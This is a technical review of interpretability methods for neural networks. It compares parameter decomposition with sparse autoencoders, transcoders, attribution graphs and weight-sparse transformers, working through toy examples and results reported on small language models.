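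On Gemma 2 2B, this reduced absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. In a benchmark of seven types of autoencoder, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew for every type except Matryoshka. But Matryoshka autoencoders did no better than other types on models trained on board games, where researchers know which facts about the board the autoencoder should find. Korznikov and colleagues also found that, on synthetic data whose features were equally common and had no hierarchy, the Matryoshka type recovered only 0.03% of the features, while another type recovered 99.9%. Nesting seems to help when general features contain narrower ones, but the researcher has to assume this in advance.

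Description length could also limit a dictionary's size, since doubling the number of latents adds one bit to the index of every active latent. In the copying example, each doubling saves fewer bits than the last but still adds one bit per active latent, so splitting eventually stops shortening the description. The stopping point would still depend on how one encodes the strengths and errors.

Another reply is that splitting gives useful levels of detail. Someone studying punctuation may want several apostrophe latents, while someone studying legal documents may need only one. This is a good reason to keep dictionaries of different sizes. But this reply doesn't address absorption, where the general latent has gaps, or the ten latents for the position of a name, which have no obvious meaning.

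A stronger reply is that many split latents are samples from a curved set of features. Days, months and years lie on circles in some language models, and a larger dictionary divides each circle into shorter arcs. Latents from two runs can fall at different points on the same circle, which fits the finding that groups of latents are more stable than individual ones. The remedy would then be to look for the whole curve or subspace, which researchers could do without decomposing any weights.

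Activation-based methods can also use a unit that better suits the linear-map example. When a language model adds two numbers, a transcoder may use a separate latent for each sum. In preliminary work from 2025, Lindsey and colleagues therefore proposed replacing such latents with a small number of linear maps, each active on some of the inputs. One map could then represent the whole copying layer. The thought experiment is therefore a good objection to ordinary transcoders, but not to every activation-based method.

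### Splitting and merging in parameter components

Parameter decomposition can also divide a network too finely. Each subcomponent has rank one, so the method has to use several for any mechanism of higher rank. Christensen and Smith saw this in a two-layer transformer they trained on sequences in which a marker token appears twice, the second time at the end. The model has to output the token that followed the marker's first appearance. Five of the six matrices they decomposed needed a single subcomponent each, but the sixth, which carries the identity of the token to be copied, needed 11.

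They believe this is because a rank-one matrix can't keep 128 possible tokens apart. If copying the token is one step of the algorithm, the method has split that step into 11 pieces. Grouping the pieces afterwards might fix this, but only about five of the 11 are active at a time, so the result would depend on α. The January 2025 method sometimes split functions for a different reason. It used a fixed number of active components for each batch, and when the inputs needed fewer, it spread single functions over several components.

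The opposite fault is merging, as in the subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting the penalty on frequent use too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents, and these have more mixed roles. So the number of subcomponents may stay steady as capacity grows but still depend on this penalty.

Absorption is possible too, even if a decomposition meets the ablation condition perfectly. Return to the directions a ("starts with S") and b ("is the word 'short'"), and suppose a layer writes p when it reads a and writes q when it reads b. Its matrix is paᵀ + qbᵀ, which has two obvious components. But the same matrix is also the sum of

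p(a − b)ᵀ and (p + q)bᵀ.

On other S words, where the activation vector is a, only the first of these components contributes, and it writes p. On "short", where the vector is a + b, the first contributes nothing because (a − b) · (a + b) = 0, and the second writes p + q. Both outputs are correct, and ablating the unneeded component fully or partly on either input doesn't change them. On "short", this alternative needs only one component, while the obvious decomposition needs both of its components, so the alternative has a lower importance penalty with the same total rank.

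The trick works only if the two properties always occur in the same proportions when they occur together. If their strengths vary independently, the contributions to a − b don't cancel, and both components are necessary. So it is unclear how often the trick would work in a real network. The capacity test wouldn't detect it, since both versions have two components. If it did work, "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'" would count as a feature under the proposed definition, because that property activates one of the components.

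## Computation spread over several layers or attention heads

When a network divides one computation between several layers, a method that reads activations in one place will find only part of it. This problem is different from feature splitting, which can happen within a single layer.

The three neurons that approximated x² in an earlier example can illustrate this. They compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), with output weights 1, 2 and 2. Suppose the first neuron is in one layer and the other two are in the next, and each layer adds its output to a running vector in which x remains available.

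| x | Added by the first layer | Added by the second layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A sparse autoencoder on the first layer's output would find a quantity equal to x, and one on the second layer's output would find a quantity that stays at zero until x = 1 and then rises. Neither quantity is a square. An autoencoder on the running vector after both layers could find x², but the activations there don't show which neurons produced it. Similarly, in the hand-built network of Braun and colleagues, which adds up wave-like functions, the value of each function appears only after the final layer.

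A parameter vector can have entries in every layer, so a single vector can contain the weights of all three neurons. It can also contain the weights of several attention heads. Researchers don't have to adapt the idea to each type of layer, but they still need a method that finds the right vector.

### The two-layer test

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues tested whether their method could find computations spread over several layers. They used a version of their network that computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 input features, with its 50 neurons split into two layers of 25. They allowed 200 components, so that about 100 could go unused.

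Each neuron's contribution to a function was measured by multiplying how strongly an input affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects the matching output. The products in each component closely matched those in the trained network, and the components used important neurons from both layers.

There were more faults than in the one-layer case. More components computed two functions instead of one, and some functions again spanned several components because the number of active components per batch was fixed.

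Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the test with their June 2025 method and added a network with 51 neurons in three layers, which computes 102 functions. The older method had worked poorly on networks with more than two layers. In each layer's input matrix, the new method found a piece for every function. As in the one-layer network, it also found one large output component, which here spans all the layers. However, the results depended on the random seed. In the two-layer network, the pieces also made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, and the developers didn't know why.

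The June method also finds only pieces of single matrices. It found the right pieces, but Bushnaq and colleagues had to work out which pieces from different layers belonged together, which they could do because they had chosen the 100 functions themselves.

### What the toy network was computing

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) later argued that the one-layer version of the network doesn't really compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Stefan Heimersheim, who helped introduce the network, is a coauthor.

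The network first gives each of the 100 inputs a random direction of length one in a 1,000-dimensional space. Let E be the matrix that does this. At the end, the transpose Eᵀ reads the values back out. Without any neurons, the output would therefore be EᵀEx. This would equal x if the directions were all at right angles, but two random directions in this space typically have an inner product of about 0.03 in size. Each output therefore contains a little of every other input. Since the target is x + ReLU(x), the neurons have to supply

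ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE.

The term Mx corrects the leakage between inputs, which nobody had intended as part of the task.

The network beat a simple baseline that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50, which is evidence that the network computed more functions than it had neurons. An active input is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, so ignoring its function gives an average squared error of 1/6. The baseline's average loss per function is half of that, about 0.083.

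Bhagat and colleagues found that this advantage depends on M. Networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat the baseline when M was set to zero. When they removed M from a network that had learned with it and continued training, the loss immediately returned to the baseline's. With random versions of M, the advantage grew with the size of the entries until they reached about 0.03, roughly the size that the random directions produce. Shi and colleagues point out that beating a baseline isn't enough without a check on the mechanism.

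The criticism doesn't fully explain the network's performance, because a solution that Bhagat and colleagues built from M alone beat the baseline by less than the trained network did. Braun and colleagues had already suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than true computation in superposition would, and called it "compressed computation" to distinguish the two.

Bhagat and colleagues tested only the one-layer network, but the algebra also applies to the two-layer version, because its layers together must supply the same sum. The finding that the trained network uses neurons in both layers for each function still holds, and the components reproduced this pattern. We can be less certain that one component per function is the correct answer, because the neurons also correct leakage between all the inputs. The test therefore shows that the method can find parts that span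 layers, but it is weaker evidence that these parts are the network's mechanisms.

A better test network may now be available. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the source of the leakage and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, which favours sharing neurons. If the network gets one function right and ignores another, its errors are 0 and 1, which total 1 whether squared or raised to the fourth power. If it compromises, with an error of 0.75 on each function, the total is 1.125 with squares but 0.63 with fourth powers, so compromising is the better option only with fourth powers.

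Their network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each function uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. When they moved one function's activations onto another function's neurons, the network's strongest output was always the second function's. They plan to test parameter decomposition on this network, but it has only one layer, so a clean test of computation across layers would need a deeper version.

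### One query for several attention heads

Attention heads can also share work. For each token, a head computes a query vector, and it computes a key vector for each token it can attend to. The inner product of the query and a key is a score, and the head converts its scores into weights that add up to one. It then copies information from each token in proportion to that token's weight. If several heads attend to the previous token, studying one of them won't reveal how widely the model uses this behaviour.

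In a language model, one large matrix produces the queries for all the attention heads in a layer, and another produces the keys. A rank-one subcomponent of the query matrix reads one direction of the input and writes one vector containing a slice for each head, so it can affect every head in the layer.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used their own method to study such a case in their small language model. One head in the second attention layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token on average, but several others also attend to it substantially. Researchers would usually call the 60% head a previous-token head and study it separately. Bushnaq and colleagues instead used three steps to look for subcomponents that produce the behaviour in all the heads.

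Bushnaq and colleagues first looked at the size of the weights. The query subcomponent and the key subcomponent mentioned earlier, which are causally important on nearly every token, had larger weights than any others in their matrices. Both had their largest weights in the previous-token head, but also had substantial weights in other heads. Bushnaq and colleagues call this kind of evidence weak, which seems right, because a trained vector will rarely be exactly zero anywhere.

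Next, they measured how strongly the two subcomponents interact at each distance between tokens. Within one head, a pair of subcomponents contributes

(response of the query subcomponent) × (u_q · R u_k) × (response of the key subcomponent)

to the score. Here u_q and u_k are the slices that the subcomponents write for that head, and R is a rotation that depends on how far apart the tokens are. To see how fixed weights can favour recent tokens, suppose both slices are (1, 0) and R turns vectors by 30° per token. The middle factor is then 0.87 for the previous token, 0.5 for the one before it, zero at a distance of three and −0.5 at a distance of four. Real heads rotate many pairs of coordinates at different speeds, but the principle is the same.

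The interaction between the two subcomponents was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. This pattern appeared in most of the layer's six heads.

They then ablated the query subcomponent. Attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. On individual texts, removing only this pair's contribution to the attention scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens. This second test is more specific, because the query subcomponent has other uses. Paired with a different key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, newlines and some common words, it makes heads attend to boundaries further back in the text.

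Together, these results are good evidence that one direction in the query weights steers several heads. It is less clear that the heads carry out a single computation. Suppose two heads separately learned to attend more to recent tokens, and both read the same direction. Their two pieces of the query matrix would then add up to another rank-one matrix, as in ping pong superposition, so the method could describe both with one subcomponent. The penalty on importance favours this if the network always needs the two pieces together. Ablating the subcomponent removes both pieces, so this test can't show whether they were one mechanism or two.

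Bushnaq and colleagues found that the heads mostly read from different parts of the running vector, with about as much overlap as expected by chance, though they describe this pattern as weak. A head in this model can read only 128 of the vector's 768 dimensions, so the model may use several heads to carry more information from the previous token. In that case, the heads would be sharing one job.

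### Grouping subcomponents across matrices

Even the previous-token behaviour requires at least two subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues connected them by measuring how they interact. They rarely used their method's automatic grouping step, because individual subcomponents were usually easy enough to interpret.

The grouping step is seriously limited for attention because it only considers whether the network needs two subcomponents at the same token position. For example, one query subcomponent in the model responds to verbs such as "is", and one key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". But the network needs the key subcomponent at "it" and the query subcomponent at "is", so the grouping step cannot detect that they work together.

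Under the description-length formula, with 1,024 components and α = 16, describing the two subcomponents separately takes 26 bits at each position, or 52 in total. Merging them would take 42 bits at each position, or 84 in total, so the method keeps them apart. A code that could describe both positions with one entry would need only 42 bits, plus a few to specify the tokens' positions. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, may present the same problem.

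By contrast, the formula would readily merge the previous-token pair, because the network needs both subcomponents at nearly every position. But it would also readily merge them with any other subcomponent that the network nearly always needs, whether or not they do related work.

Mechanisms that span layers are at a further disadvantage. A mechanism in two layers needs at least two subcomponents, so the penalty on importance counts it at least twice, much as the 2025 formula assigned it a higher rank. Bushnaq and colleagues have suggested subcomponents with one rank-one piece in every matrix of the network, which could avoid this repeated counting. For now, the clearest evidence for components that span layers comes from toy networks whose functions the researchers knew in advance.

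### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Researchers who start from activations have also studied several layers together. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that read the activations of several layers and reconstruct all of them from one list of latents. In the x² example, one latent could represent "x is about 3" and contribute 3 to the first layer's reconstruction and 6 to the second's. Braun and colleagues accept that a crosscoder can find a representation that spans layers, but object that it still describes the results of the mechanisms and doesn't immediately show how to divide up the mechanisms themselves. Here, the latent would show that the two layers' outputs belong together, but not that the second layer has neurons with thresholds at 1 and 2.

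Cross-layer transcoders get closer to the computation, because they predict the MLPs' outputs from the input to an earlier MLP. Three latents that read x at the first layer, with thresholds at 0, 1 and 2, could reproduce the whole table above. In the small language model, the latents are also fairly easy to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues asked another language model to pick out the one text that didn't belong in a set. It did about as well with cross-layer transcoders trained on activations as with parameter subcomponents, when the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1.

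However, a cross-layer transcoder may skip steps that the network takes. In the x² example, two of the three latents do what second-layer neurons do but read from the first layer. This is harmless because x is available to both layers. But suppose a word makes the first layer write a signal b, and the second layer responds to b by writing c. An accurate account needs two latents, one for each step. A transcoder could use a single latent that responds to the word and writes both b and c. Both versions give the same predictions on every such input, but training favours the single latent because it is sparser.

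If a researcher removes b before the second layer, the network stops writing c, but the transcoder's account still predicts that it will write c.

Skipping steps can be useful when later layers only strengthen a signal, because a single latent can then replace a long chain of near-copies and make the account easier to follow. This is a good reason to use cross-layer transcoders to see where information goes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network computes c. Researchers can expose a skipped step by changing b in the real network, but they first have to suspect that b matters. Transcoders that each write only to their own layer can't skip steps this way, but they need separate latents when two layers share one function.

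Parameter decomposition prevents this particular shortcut because its components run inside the original network, where only the second layer's weights can produce c, and they need b as input. However, the method splits a function spread over several layers into separate pieces, which someone then has to group.

Cross-layer transcoders replace only the MLPs, so attention has to be handled separately. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence each other, to attention layers. If the activations at two tokens are sums of latents, a head's score is a sum of contributions from pairs of latents. This parallels the formula for pairs of subcomponents, and it means that an activation-based method can also explain why a head attends to a particular token. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed the competing approach, Kamath and colleagues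 did not find a way to divide attention layers into units that may span several heads.

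## From a list of features to an account of the circuit

A circuit consists of parts and the connections between them, but sparse autoencoders and transcoders are designed to find only the parts. Their sparsity penalty keeps the number of active latents low without limiting how many connections the latents have. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from a member of an interpretability team at OpenAI, therefore treats sparse activations and sparse circuits as separate goals. Some activation-based methods, such as Jacobian sparse autoencoders, also encourage sparse connections.

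The pentagon from the toy model of superposition shows why connections aren't sparse by default. Suppose five latents in one layer write to the five corners of the pentagon, and five latents in the next layer read the same five directions. The task only requires each early latent to activate its counterpart, which takes five connections. But the direct connection between two latents is the inner product of the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. In a pentagon, five of these connections have strength 1, ten have strength 0.31 and ten have strength −0.81, so none is zero. If only one early latent is active at a time, at strength 1, and the later latents ignore any input below 0.4, the other 20 connections have no effect, but they still appear in the weights.

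Larger dictionaries make this worse, because the number of possible connections grows with the product of the dictionary sizes. There are 16 million possible connections between two layers with 4,000 latents each, and about a billion between two layers with 32,000 each.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which avoid most of this clutter by explaining one prompt at a time. Researchers replace the model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders and call the result a replacement model. As with a spliced autoencoder, they add the reconstruction error on the prompt back as a constant, called an error term. They also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. Each latent's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the error terms.

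For example, suppose a latent receives a contribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1 from one earlier latent, 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 from another, and 0.4 from the error terms, for a total of 1.1. The graph has an arrow for each contribution. Inactive latents contribute nothing, so the graph omits most possible connections. The 0.4 remains unexplained, because an error term is whatever the transcoders missed.

The error terms make the replacement model's output match the original model's on this prompt, however poor the transcoders are, so the match is no evidence that the graph is faithful. Researchers have to test that separately, for instance by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

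Anthropic's own researchers treat faithfulness as an open problem. Olah's experiment with the absolute-value layer, described earlier, showed that a transcoder can give the right outputs using a different computation from the layer's. Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in the model's computation, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known.

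### Large connections that do nothing

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but the fixed part of each connection, which Anthropic calls a virtual weight, is the same on every prompt. If researchers could read the virtual weights directly, they would have a description of the whole model. Unneeded connections like those in the pentagon example make this difficult. Anthropic calls them interference weights, meaning virtual weights that either don't matter to the model's behaviour or make it worse.

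Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers fitted a transcoder with 4,096 latents and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. Most of the increase comes from expanding connections that were stored in compressed form. For example, connecting 4,096 latents to 4,096 output tokens through a 256-dimensional running vector takes two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers in total, but writing out a weight for each pair of latent and token takes 16.8 million.

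They then measured two properties of the virtual weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions on average, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they ablate the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

The token "IN" is a good example. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the right continuation after "IN" is "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It rarely has much effect, because other paths through the model outweigh it. It is around a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" to second place.

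The size of a virtual weight is sometimes a useful guide. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favour pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But for a latent that mostly responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights favour Arabic script, which is misleading. Someone looking only at the size of the weights couldn't tell these cases apart.

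Reading one path at a time can also be misleading. One latent is active on line breaks, but its largest positive inputs from the direct path come from positions in the text, so it appears to track position. Position also affects the latent through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant offset.

Ablating the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and ablating 85% raised it by 0.1. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the model. The researchers estimate that even the helpful virtual weights outnumber the original parameters. They suspect that a better set of features would give a sparser result, and think that finding one matters more than improving the measure of effectiveness. So interference explains part of the gap between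 features and circuits, but removing it still leaves too many connections for anyone to read as a circuit.

### A different kind of function

Bushnaq and colleagues also object that a transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it replaces, an objection that would apply even if the connections were sparse. An MLP in their small language model has 3,072 neurons, while a transcoder for it may have 32,000 latents, each with its own threshold. The transcoder can therefore compute things that the MLP can't, and there is no general way to translate an account of the latents into an account of the MLP's weights and neurons. They argue that this makes it hard to predict how editing the weights will change the model, or what the model will do on unfamiliar text.

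Parameter components don't have this problem, since any combination of them is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. Neurons don't have it either. Arora and colleagues built a complete method for tracing circuits made of MLP neurons without replacing the original layers. The objection is also weaker for the many late-layer latents that nearly match a single neuron, because it is clear which weights they correspond to.

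### Replacing all four MLPs

If a decomposition has found the right parts, running the model with only the active parts should give nearly the same predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues used this test to compare their method with transcoders. They replaced all four MLPs of the small language model at once and measured how much the loss rose.

Equal sparsity has no obvious definition here, because a subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, and each MLP has two, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers. Sparsity was therefore counted in three ways: active parts per module, active parts for each MLP output, and the total number of parameters in the active parts. At the same sparsity under all three counts, parameter decomposition increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations.

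They acknowledge that this comparison favours parameter decomposition, because it was trained on the model's final predictions and the transcoders weren't. When they trained the transcoders on the final predictions too, the advantage disappeared. With 16 active latents per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for parameter decomposition.

However, these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. When all the MLPs are replaced, a transcoder can read either the activations of the original model or the activations that earlier transcoders have altered. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP computes should do about equally well in both cases. The table gives the increase in loss for transcoders that each write to a single layer.

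| Method | Tested as in training | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders that trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders that trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders that trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying the MLPs. This seems right for the transcoders in the top row, which saw those errors during training. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the stability of their own method to its training, which partly ablates random subsets of subcomponents in random subsets of matrices and so already includes conditions like those of every test. Some of the stability may therefore come from more varied training, and transcoders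 trained under several conditions at once would be a fairer comparison. As elsewhere, the developers of parameter decomposition ran the comparison.

They also measured the loss with their decomposition applied to both the attention layers and the MLPs. The right-hand column below gives the point in training at which the original model had reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Share of the original training |
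|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, with random ablation of the unneeded ones | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random ablation gives a lower loss because it leaves the unneeded subcomponents at about half strength on average, and together they evidently still do something useful. The increase of 0.23, from 2.71 to 2.94, is also smaller than the increases of 0.32 to 0.42 in the MLP comparison, so the two evaluations must differ in more than the layers they cover.

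Bushnaq and colleagues found only one published figure to compare with the right-hand column, and it is for GPT-4. Replacing a single layer of that model with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents raised its loss to that of a model with 10% of the training. Their own figures compare well with this, since they decomposed a whole model rather than one layer. But losing a given share of training may mean something quite different for a 67-million-parameter model than for GPT-4.

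Neither approach's parts are clearly easier to interpret. In the odd-one-out test from the previous section, where guessing succeeds 20% of the time, subcomponents roughly matched transcoders trained on activations and beat transcoders trained on final predictions. This comparison excludes importances below 0.1, a cutoff that dramatically improved the subcomponents' scores. The cutoff is defensible because it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

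### How the model chooses "her"

Parameter decomposition also starts with a list of parts, so it needs a way to connect them. Bushnaq and colleagues use attribution graphs too, with subcomponents in place of latents. The strength of the arrow from subcomponent c′ to subcomponent c is

(how much c's activation changes per unit of change in c′'s activation) × (activation of c′) × (causal importance of c′).

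The first factor is a gradient between two subcomponents. It is blocked from passing through any others, so it measures only the direct influence of one on the other.

In one case study, the model reads "The princess lost" and gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The study found 150 subcomponents that matter for this prediction. The two strongest paths in the graph are easy to follow. In one, a subcomponent in the first MLP responds to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries information about the subject's gender to the position of "lost". Ablating the last subcomponent on this path makes "his" the most likely next word. In the other, the third MLP detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. Even here the subcomponents aren't entirely specialized, since one that responds to words about women is also active in other contexts, such as scientific text.

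Six subcomponents are enough for the model to predict "his" after "The prince lost". When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only those six, the model again predicted "his". The model therefore seems to predict male pronouns by default and switch to female ones when it detects a female subject.

Graphs this small can be incomplete. For the princess prompt, too, six subcomponents are enough, and with only those six left on, the probability of "her" rises from 0.586 to 0.895. But an adversary that can turn the other subcomponents back on reduces it to below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress the paths that lead to other words. With the graph of 150, the probability under the same attack is much higher, at 0.443, but they don't try to explain the whole graph. They think this problem affects much of the research on circuits,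 because researchers usually find a circuit by removing everything else at once and checking the output.

### What happens at the neurons

These graphs show how strongly one part influenced another on a given prompt, but not how the parts combine. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. A full explanation would have to be an algorithm that someone could run in place of the model.

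The missing part is the nonlinear functions. Suppose two subcomponents each contribute 1 to the input of a neuron. If the neuron computes ReLU(a + b), it outputs 2, and would output 1 with either subcomponent alone. If it computes ReLU(a + b − 1), it outputs 1, and would output 0 with either alone. The first neuron adds its inputs, while the second is active only when both are present. But the gradient with respect to each input is 1 in both cases, so the arrows into the neuron are identical.

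Gradients can also miss an influence almost completely. Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. The first token gets a weight of 0.99995, and a small change in its score barely changes that weight. Multiplying the gradient by the score therefore gives an attribution of only about 0.0005. But ablating whatever produces the score of 10 would make the two scores equal and reduce the token's weight to 0.5.

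Attribution graphs built from transcoders avoid the problem with attention by holding the attention patterns fixed, but then they can't explain why the model attends where it does. They also handle the MLPs more simply by replacing each one with a different function, in which every latent has its own threshold and latents don't interact at shared neurons. In parameter decomposition, a subcomponent of an MLP's first matrix can write to all 3,072 neurons, so many subcomponents may interact at the same neuron. The preliminary evidence that these interactions are simpler than the worst case is encouraging, but until someone can describe them, parameter decomposition will have divided up the weights without explaining what they compute together.

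### Editing the emoticons

Researchers can test whether they understand a part by changing it and seeing whether the model changes as they expect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the small language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, which ends in the letter "o". They couldn't simply raise the probability of "o" after every colon, since most colons don't start an emoticon.

They found six subcomponents in the third MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon and rarely elsewhere, and edited one of them. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with −αô, where ô is the direction that raises the probability of "o" and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons. For instance, with α = 3 and a reading of −4, the edited subcomponent adds 12ô.

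As intended, the edit made the model predict "o" after the start of an emoticon. Side effects were measured by comparing the edited and original models' predictions on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on other text where the subcomponent isn't important. LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank changes to a weight matrix, were also trained to make the same change while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. Adapters trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons, but more in other text. Adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit in both.

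So the edit is not yet a better way to change a model. Bushnaq and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say they deliberately chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. But the edit needed no training, and they used the first interpretable editing method they tried. The adapters also relied on the decomposition, because their training examples were the places where the chosen subcomponent was important.

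The experiment is a fairly modest test of understanding. The researchers had to know when the subcomponent is active and which direction raises the probability of "o", but not how the model recognises an emoticon or what the subcomponent originally wrote. Someone with a transcoder latent for emoticons could add the same direction to the activations whenever that latent is active, and the experiment didn't compare the two methods. The subcomponent does clearly offer a place in the weights to make the change permanent.

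### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can train a network to have few connections instead of looking for sparse connections in an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which researchers can read directly, without a dictionary or a decomposition.

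To find the circuit for a simple task, Gao and colleagues removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model with a similar loss. When they ablated only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely. They say some of the circuits are simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard.

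A small circuit for one task doesn't explain everything a weight does, because the weight may also take part in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. They ablated the weight, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a rule covering those places as a short computer program.

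They test the rule by ablating the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, and then only where it does. Suppose ablating a weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.004. If ablating it only where the rule doesn't apply raises the loss to 2.0004, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. If ablating it only where the rule applies raises the loss to 2.0038, 5% of the effect lies outside the rule. A rule passes if it accounts for at least 75% of the effect, leaves no more than 25% outside it, and applies to no more than half of all positions in the text. One weight in the OpenAI model, for example, matters almost only at the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

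According to the abstract, 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have a single short description of this kind. The detailed results depend on how strict the test is. The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed on one new sample of text and the share that passed reliably across ten samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
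| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse models do better by either standard, and their advantage is proportionally larger on the stricter test. The exact percentages are less reliable, because using a different language model to write the rules changed them by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The percentages may also be too low, since the rules can only refer to nearby tokens. For example, one weight helps the model avoid closing a quotation too early. No rule about the current token alone could describe when this weight matters, but a rule that could look back up to eight tokens passed easily.

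Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. This limitation matters less in a sparse model, because each weight connects two known places and there are few other weights to consider. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has only nine nonzero input weights. Separate rules for these weights pick out numbers with one, two or three digits, among other things, which are distinctions that the label "responds to numbers" would miss.

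But a circuit extracted from a sparse model may still misrepresent that model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main OpenAI results and presented evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. Sparse weights leave few connections to read, but researchers still choose which of them to keep when they extract a circuit for a task, and that choice can be wrong, as it was for "her".

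The greater obstacle is cost. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely expensive to train and run, and think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a frontier model this way. Making the weights sparser also makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. A new sparse model also doesn't explain an existing dense one, which may have learned to do the same task differently.

To connect sparse models to dense ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps, called bridges, that convert between their activations at each layer. They trained the pair so that text can pass through a mixture of sparse and dense layers and still give good predictions. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim to extract circuits from dense models without training a sparse model or a separate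 dictionary. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their method to large dense models once someone finds a way to divide the parameters into interpretable pieces, and they name parameter decomposition as one candidate.

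## Why activations may be needed all the same

Both sides of this debate agree that a network computes with its weights. Anthropic researchers' study of interference weights, in Transformer Circuits Thread, even treats weights as the most natural parts for describing a whole network, because a weight has the same direct effect in every context. On the other side, Goodfire, in its summary of the 2026 decomposition, asks researchers to understand a model's computations in addition to their inputs and outputs.

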